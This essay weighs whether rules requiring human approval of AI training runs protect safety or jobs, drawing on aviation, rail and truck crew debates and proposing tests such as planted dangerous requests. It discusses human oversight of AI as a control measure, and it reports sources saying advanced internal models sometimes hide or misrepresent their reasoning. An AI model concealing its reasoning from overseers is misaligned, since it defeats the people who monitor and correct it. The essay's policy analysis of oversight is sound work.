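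The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at the company's invitation. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The three said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

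Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the investigation found. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but a researcher who talks to evaluators every week will eventually say something a manager would rather have kept internal. An approver would be in the same position, so the draft demand lets approvers talk to evaluators under rules agreed in advance and has an arbitrator look at the evidence before a dismissal.

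The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers may affect many other employees. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports the researchers' warning of a "chilling" effect on other staff. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, employees who don't know exactly what is allowed will probably avoid some things that are. An approver who is unsure whether refusing could end their career will find reasons to approve.

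Employees have kept talking to journalists, at least anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first. People who agree to talk anonymously about a danger are more likely than their colleagues to be worried about it, so we can't tell from the article how common these views are.

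Both companies replied that they are willing to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Employees could reasonably answer that if Amodei means it, he loses little by letting some of them check this before each large training run.

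Some of Mills's sources thought companies might keep their most capable models internal and sell only products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outside researchers and customers would also be unable to examine those models, leaving employees as almost the only people who could notice a problem. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it, so those employees would need time, access to the records and some way to say no.

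## How to tell a safety requirement from job protection

An AI researcher who demands human approval for large training runs is also asking the company to keep employing people who can approve them. The rule would protect the researcher's salary, unvested shares and influence over what the company builds at a time when AI agents are becoming able to take over the job.

The charge of job protection is about more than motive. The people asking for the rule are also the experts on which actions are consequential, so they could lengthen the list of actions that need approval whenever approvers ran short of work. A legislator who later wanted to know whether the rule was still necessary would naturally ask the approvers. Outsiders would struggle to contradict them, because a company might go years without a disaster whether its approval rule was vital or useless.

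Schulman saw this problem when he proposed his approval "leash" in 2023. New York's subway trains still have conductors as well as drivers, he said, because the conductors' union lobbied for them. He could imagine every occupation pressing the government in the same way, until regulators stopped AI from doing things it should be able to do. He considered this the most serious flaw in his proposal, since it would remove many of the benefits of AI. Much of that loss would fall on the public. If automated research would have led to a useful drug a year earlier, patients would wait an extra year for it so that researchers could keep their jobs.

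### Why the motive doesn't settle the question

A surgeon who earns money by operating may still be right that a patient needs an operation, so the patient should get a second opinion rather than assume the surgeon is wrong. The same reasoning applies to subway conductors, who open and close the doors and watch the platform as the train leaves. Whether a driver with cameras could do this as safely depends on the accidents that would result, not on whether the union lobbies to keep conductors.

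Companies that oppose an approval rule also have something to gain, since without it they would save the approvers' pay and, more importantly, release models sooner. An executive who calls the rule job protection may be right, but would have the same incentive to say so if it were a real safety requirement.

Many researchers also own shares in their company, so an approval rule that protects their jobs can still lose them money. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and holds shares worth $10 million. If the rule makes the company worth 10% less, the researcher loses $1 million, or a year's pay. The rule would have to keep them employed for more than an extra year to make up for that loss. Someone with the same salary and $50 million in shares would need more than five extra years. The senior researchers with the most influence may therefore have a financial reason to oppose the rule,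 while a new employee with few shares has a reason to support it.

A company that suspects its staff want an approval rule mainly to protect their jobs could offer them job security without the rule, for example by guaranteeing everyone's pay for five years. If they then dropped their demand for the rule, that would show they mainly wanted job security. A union's public statements are a less reliable guide, because US labour law gives it a reason to present a safety demand as a demand about jobs.

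### What the law counts as featherbedding

US law forbids very little featherbedding. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 prohibits unions from making an employer pay "for services which are not performed or not to be performed", and the Supreme Court interpreted that ban narrowly in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953).

The case was about a practice called "setting bogus". Advertisers often sent newspapers a cardboard mould for casting a printing plate, so nobody at the newspaper had to set the advertisement in type. The printers' union got publishers to agree that its members would set local advertisements in type anyway, at their regular pay. Printers usually melted the type down without using it. The work took 2–5% of their time and cost the New York Times about $150,000 a year.

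The Court called the practice wasteful but ruled that the union could insist on it. The printers had done the work, so the publishers weren't paying for services that nobody performed. Unions and employers could decide for themselves what work was worth paying for, including make-work.

The House of Representatives had passed a bill with a much wider ban, on making employers hire more people than they "reasonably required". Senator Robert Taft, one of the Act's sponsors, disliked featherbedding but thought it almost impossible for courts to decide how many workers were too many in hundreds of industries. As an example of what the final version would forbid, he described a union that demands ten musicians where there is room for six and makes the employer pay the other four for nothing.

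Justice Douglas dissented in *American Newspaper Publishers Ass'n v. National Labor Relations Board* because he couldn't see how setting type only to throw it away was a service to a newspaper. But even he thought the Act allowed unions to have two men do one man's work.

People who approve AI actions would easily pass this legal test. Someone who clicks "approve" all day is performing a service, even if a useless one, so a union could probably demand 500 unnecessary approvers without breaking the featherbedding law. The fact that an approval rule is legal is therefore no evidence that it makes anything safer. Taft's worry also applies here, since a judge would have no good way to decide whether an AI company needs 5 approvers or 50.

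Employers as well as workers can profit from a wasteful rule. Some employers liked the rule on "bogus", which required printers to set type for an advertisement even when the newspaper already had a mould of it. Publishers who had paid to set an advertisement themselves were glad that their competitors couldn't just use a cheap mould.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the legal shops are shut. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, and both groups get what they want.

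Yandle began his career thinking that regulators chose expensive rules because they didn't understand economics. After working in government, he concluded that many of them understood it well, and that some industries feared losing the costly rules they were under. He thought companies and workers both wanted protection from competition and technological change, and that a well-designed regulation could provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

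A researcher may support an approval requirement both because they sincerely fear a catastrophe and because they want to keep their job. Large companies could also gain from a requirement that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. Thirty approvers at $1 million a year each would cost $30 million, a negligible expense for a company worth more than a trillion dollars but too much for a start-up with a budget of $50 million. If a leading AI company supports a law that makes every developer employ a fixed number of approvers, its support may therefore have little to do with safety.

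Yandle also explained that regulators often choose crude rules because a simple, uniform rule is easier to enforce and leaves officials with fewer decisions to get wrong. For example, regulators required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a plant-wide target would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. An agency regulating AI would face the same temptation to count approval signatures, because judging whether the reviewers catch anything is harder.

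Such rules are also hard to repeal because the people who gain from them fought to get them. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which revisits the theory from inside several US administrations, found that the alliance was universal but the winning moral argument varied a lot between administrations. A rule passed because of fears about runaway AI might therefore survive on a different argument after the danger had gone.

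The theory explains who supports a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. The Baptists could be right about alcohol even if the bootleggers agree with them. To judge whether a human role is worth keeping, it helps to look at industries where workers have defended one on safety grounds.

### Two people in a train

US rail unions have long wanted a law requiring at least two people, normally an engineer and a conductor, on freight trains. Their case grew stronger in July 2013, when a parked oil train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Its only crew member had left it for the night. But Canadian investigators couldn't conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

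When the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two-person train crews in 2016, it conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether trains with one person were less safe. It abandoned the proposal under the next president in 2019, then adopted a similar rule under his successor in 2024. The railroads objected that the agency still lacked proof and that automatic braking already prevented many of the errors a conductor might catch. The unions replied that a second person helps in emergencies, when the engineer may have to stay with the locomotive.

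The 2024 rule allows exceptions to its requirement for a second person on a train. A railroad can apply to run trains with one person if it submits a risk assessment, and some small railroads that already ran trains that way could continue.

A divided federal appeals court has upheld the rule. According to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*, the majority rejected the industry's complaint of government overreach and found that the agency had reasonably justified its safety rationale. The unions' win is weak evidence that they were right about safety, because judges in such cases ask whether an agency gave adequate reasons, and an agency can do that without showing that a second person prevents accidents. The regulator also changed its position twice in eight years, which the evidence alone is unlikely to explain.

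### Two pilots in a cockpit

Pilots have a better-documented case. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which now carry extra pilots so that each can rest. Later, a single pilot could fly the whole flight.

Pilots' unions want at least two pilots in the cockpit of every passenger aircraft at all times. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign on behalf of cabin crew, engineers and other aviation workers. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* gives three safety reasons: pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency, and take over if a colleague collapses. It also accuses the manufacturers of cost-cutting.

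The campaign is openly about jobs as well as safety. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower," and describes smaller cockpit crews as the start of "automation-driven de-staffing" across aviation. A critic could quote this as proof that the safety argument is a pretext, but someone without a pilot's job to protect has examined that argument.

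The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research institutes to study whether one pilot alone during cruise could be as safe as two (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two flight simulator experiments.

The simulator results were mixed. Lone pilots found the workload comfortable but boring. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. In another test, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. Nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

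Other problems were harder to solve through design. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so a sleeping colleague is of limited use in a sudden emergency. Toilet breaks were also a problem for a lone pilot. In an earlier simulation, a pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other had become incapacitated, and the researchers found no sensor as reliable as a pilot at detecting this. Rutten and colleagues also found no technology or procedure that could fully replace one pilot checking another's decisions.

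The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that one pilot is dangerous. They couldn't estimate how effective some of the new systems that were supposed to help would be, because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. This was enough to decide the matter because the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to remove the second pilot.

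EASA accepted the result and shifted its focus to improving cockpits for two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only after the new technology was shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flights. The trade publication afm.aero wrote in *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) that this effectively halted regulatory progress on reducing crews. The unions were still campaigning in late 2026 because manufacturers and some airlines hadn't given up the idea.

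A separate US decision shows what can go wrong when a regulator waives a two-person requirement. From 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some operators fly certain Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot, although the jets' certification required two. It withdrew this permission in September 2026. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, says the change affects about 1,250 aircraft. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), from the German site aero.de, reports that a review begun in 2024 had found widespread violations, including incomplete records, improper simulator training and faulty pilot checks. The FAA had already revoked or refused to renew the exemptions of 13 of 14 operators.

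Over 18 years, these jets had about twice as many single-pilot accidents as two similar Citation models certified for single-pilot flight. Both groups flew with only one pilot, so the comparison doesn't show that a second would have helped. It is better evidence that pilots need proper training to fly alone, or that the aircraft differ. The exemption had safety conditions, but many operators didn't meet them, and the FAA took decades to act.

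### A person in a driverless truck

The case for human operators in self-driving trucks is the least settled. In 2023 the Teamsters union backed a California bill that would have required a trained person in every self-driving truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds. It would also have required the state to report on how the trucks affected public safety and employment, so its supporters were open about their interest in jobs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's motor vehicle department could already regulate the trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

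Neither veto settled whether a person in the cab prevents crashes. The best-known evidence is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the operator had been looking at a phone instead of the road, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators badly. A law requiring an operator would not have prevented the crash, because the car already had one.

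Companies also disagree about the operator. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. Aurora said the person wasn't necessary for safety. Paccar had no driver's job to protect, so its request can't have been featherbedding, though it may have wanted protection from blame.

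### Two versions of an approval rule

These cases suggest five questions for testing an approval rule for AI research. The questions are easiest to answer for written rules, so the table gives two invented examples: a risk-based rule, which should pass all five tests, and a staffing rule, which should fail them.

| Term | Risk-based rule | Staffing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need approval | Large training runs, first internal use of a new model, changes to the monitoring system | Every code change |
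| Number of approvers | As many as the reviews require | At least 500 |
| Who may approve | Two people who have passed an exam on the work, one of them from outside the company | Any employee in a research job |
| After a refusal | The action stops until an outside panel decides | A manager may ask another approver |
| What the company publishes | The share of planted dangerous requests that approvers catch | The number of approvals |
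| When the rule ends | When another method has caught at least as many planted requests for two generations of models | When the approvers agree to end it |

**Does the rule depend on risk or on headcount?** One test is to imagine that the company halves the number of dangerous actions it takes. Approvers would have less to review, so the company could employ fewer of them under the risk-based rule, but the staffing rule would still require 500. The risk-based rule could also require more people than the staffing rule if the company started a great many training runs.

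A fixed number of people can be a safety requirement rather than featherbedding. A second pilot is useful even on an uneventful flight because either pilot could collapse at any moment. An AI company might likewise need a minimum number of approvers so that enough people witness what it does. If each witness has the 5% chance of reporting used earlier, 30 independent witnesses would expose an improper instruction 79% of the time. That calculation is a reason to require 30 approvers, and critics can test it by disputing the 5%. The same reasoning doesn't support requiring 500 people who each see a different code change, because each change would have only one witness.

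**Must approvers be competent and able to refuse?** The Citation exemptions failed partly because some operators' simulator training didn't follow the rules, and the Tempe crash happened even though a person was there to brake. The exam in the risk-based rule is meant to prevent the first kind of failure. It can't make approvers pay attention, so the company must also test them with planted requests.

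The power to refuse is just as important. Suppose each approver under the staffing rule independently has a 50% chance of refusing a dangerous change. If a manager can ask up to five of them in turn, the chance that at least one approves is 97%, so the rule would rarely block the change even with fairly careful reviewers.

US legislators have written both weak and strong powers for human reviewers into laws and bills. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a Virginia law that requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and warns that even a cursory review can become an escape clause. A California bill would let people who work on critical infrastructure overrule an AI model without interference. Its drafters originally also wanted to ban performance targets that push workers to accept the model's recommendations.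 Another California proposal would make anyone who reviews an AI recommendation to fire an employee gather their own evidence first.

Khan also notes that unions see human review laws as vital protection against job losses. The stronger bills may protect jobs better than the weak ones, since a reviewer who has to collect evidence takes longer. But collecting evidence is also what makes the review useful, so a demand for more reviewing time isn't suspicious just because someone is paid for it.

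**Could outsiders do the approving?** Employees' answers to this question are better evidence of their motives than their answers to the others. Employees who want the rule for safety should accept a qualified approver from another organisation. This is practical, since METR already has six people with employee-like access at Anthropic, although they don't currently approve anything. Employees who insist that every approver come from the current staff need to explain why.

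A preference for inside approvers may have a good explanation. Outsiders know the code less well, and a company can more easily keep them away from the informal conversations where problems first come up. This is a reason to require one inside and one outside approver, as the risk-based rule does. Outsiders also gain an interest in keeping the requirement once approving becomes their job. An evaluation company that earns $20 million a year from approvals will be reluctant to say they are no longer needed. Its fee should therefore come from a fund that also pays for testing alternatives, so that the company still has work if the rule ends.

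Another useful question is which part of the job requires a particular person in a particular place. Rutten and colleagues considered help from the ground as a way to partly make up for a missing pilot, and US railroads have suggested moving some conductors from the cab to trucks beside the track. In AI research, an engineer might be needed to explain an experiment to the approver, but not to approve it.

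**Does anyone measure the results?** Rail regulators argued for years without good data because serious accidents are rare and few US freight trains run with a one-person crew. AI companies can collect data much more easily because they can plant harmless copies of dangerous requests whenever they like. If approvers caught 100 of 200 planted requests, the company could be fairly confident that their true catch rate was between 43% and 57%. It could repeat the test every month without waiting for a disaster.

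The staffing rule counts approvals, which measures effort. Setting bogus would score well on that measure because printers completed many advertisements, even though the work was unnecessary. Approvers who want the rule mainly for their jobs and a company that wants to look careful both have a reason to prefer this kind of figure. If both oppose planted tests, they have probably formed the kind of alliance Yandle described.

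A low catch rate wouldn't prove that the approvers were just protecting their jobs. They might be trying hard with too little time or information. The company should fix those problems and test again. If the rate stays low, the company shouldn't keep the rule just because the approvers mean well.

**Under what condition does the rule end?** The unions demand two pilots at every stage of every flight and give no condition for ending the requirement. EASA reached a similar practical conclusion but stated what could change that conclusion. Its standard is achievable in principle, because the new technology has to match two ordinary pilots, who make mistakes too. A rule that lasted until AI was "proven safe" would in practice be permanent, since nobody knows how to prove that.

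The risk-based rule uses this approach. The alternative method, which might be software, reviews the same requests as the human approvers but does not affect the outcome. If it catches at least as many planted dangers as they do through two generations of models, the company may rely on it. Requiring two generations guards against a method that works only on the current model.

Employees would probably lose some jobs under this condition, whereas the staffing rule ends only when the approvers vote to eliminate their own jobs. Anthropic's automated check already caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so a rule requiring people to approve individual commands might not last long. Researchers who accept that result, and ask to keep human approval only for decisions where people still do better, are much harder to accuse of protecting unnecessary jobs.

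A company also has to be able to reverse its decision to stop requiring human approval. The Citation exemptions lasted about 40 years, and the FAA's review found the widespread violations only near the end. The company should therefore keep planting dangerous requests after the requirement ends, and bring people back if the software starts to miss them. Bringing people back is hard because the former approvers may have left or forgotten how to judge the work, so the company might have to pay a few people to stay in practice even while it doesn't need them.

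Paying reserve approvers can be a safety measure even when they have little to do, just as fire departments pay firefighters between fires, though it would look a lot like job protection. The number of reserves should depend on how quickly the company could train replacements and how much damage its AI agents could do in the meantime. If training an approver takes three months and developing a new model takes two, the company needs its reserves on the payroll before anything goes wrong.
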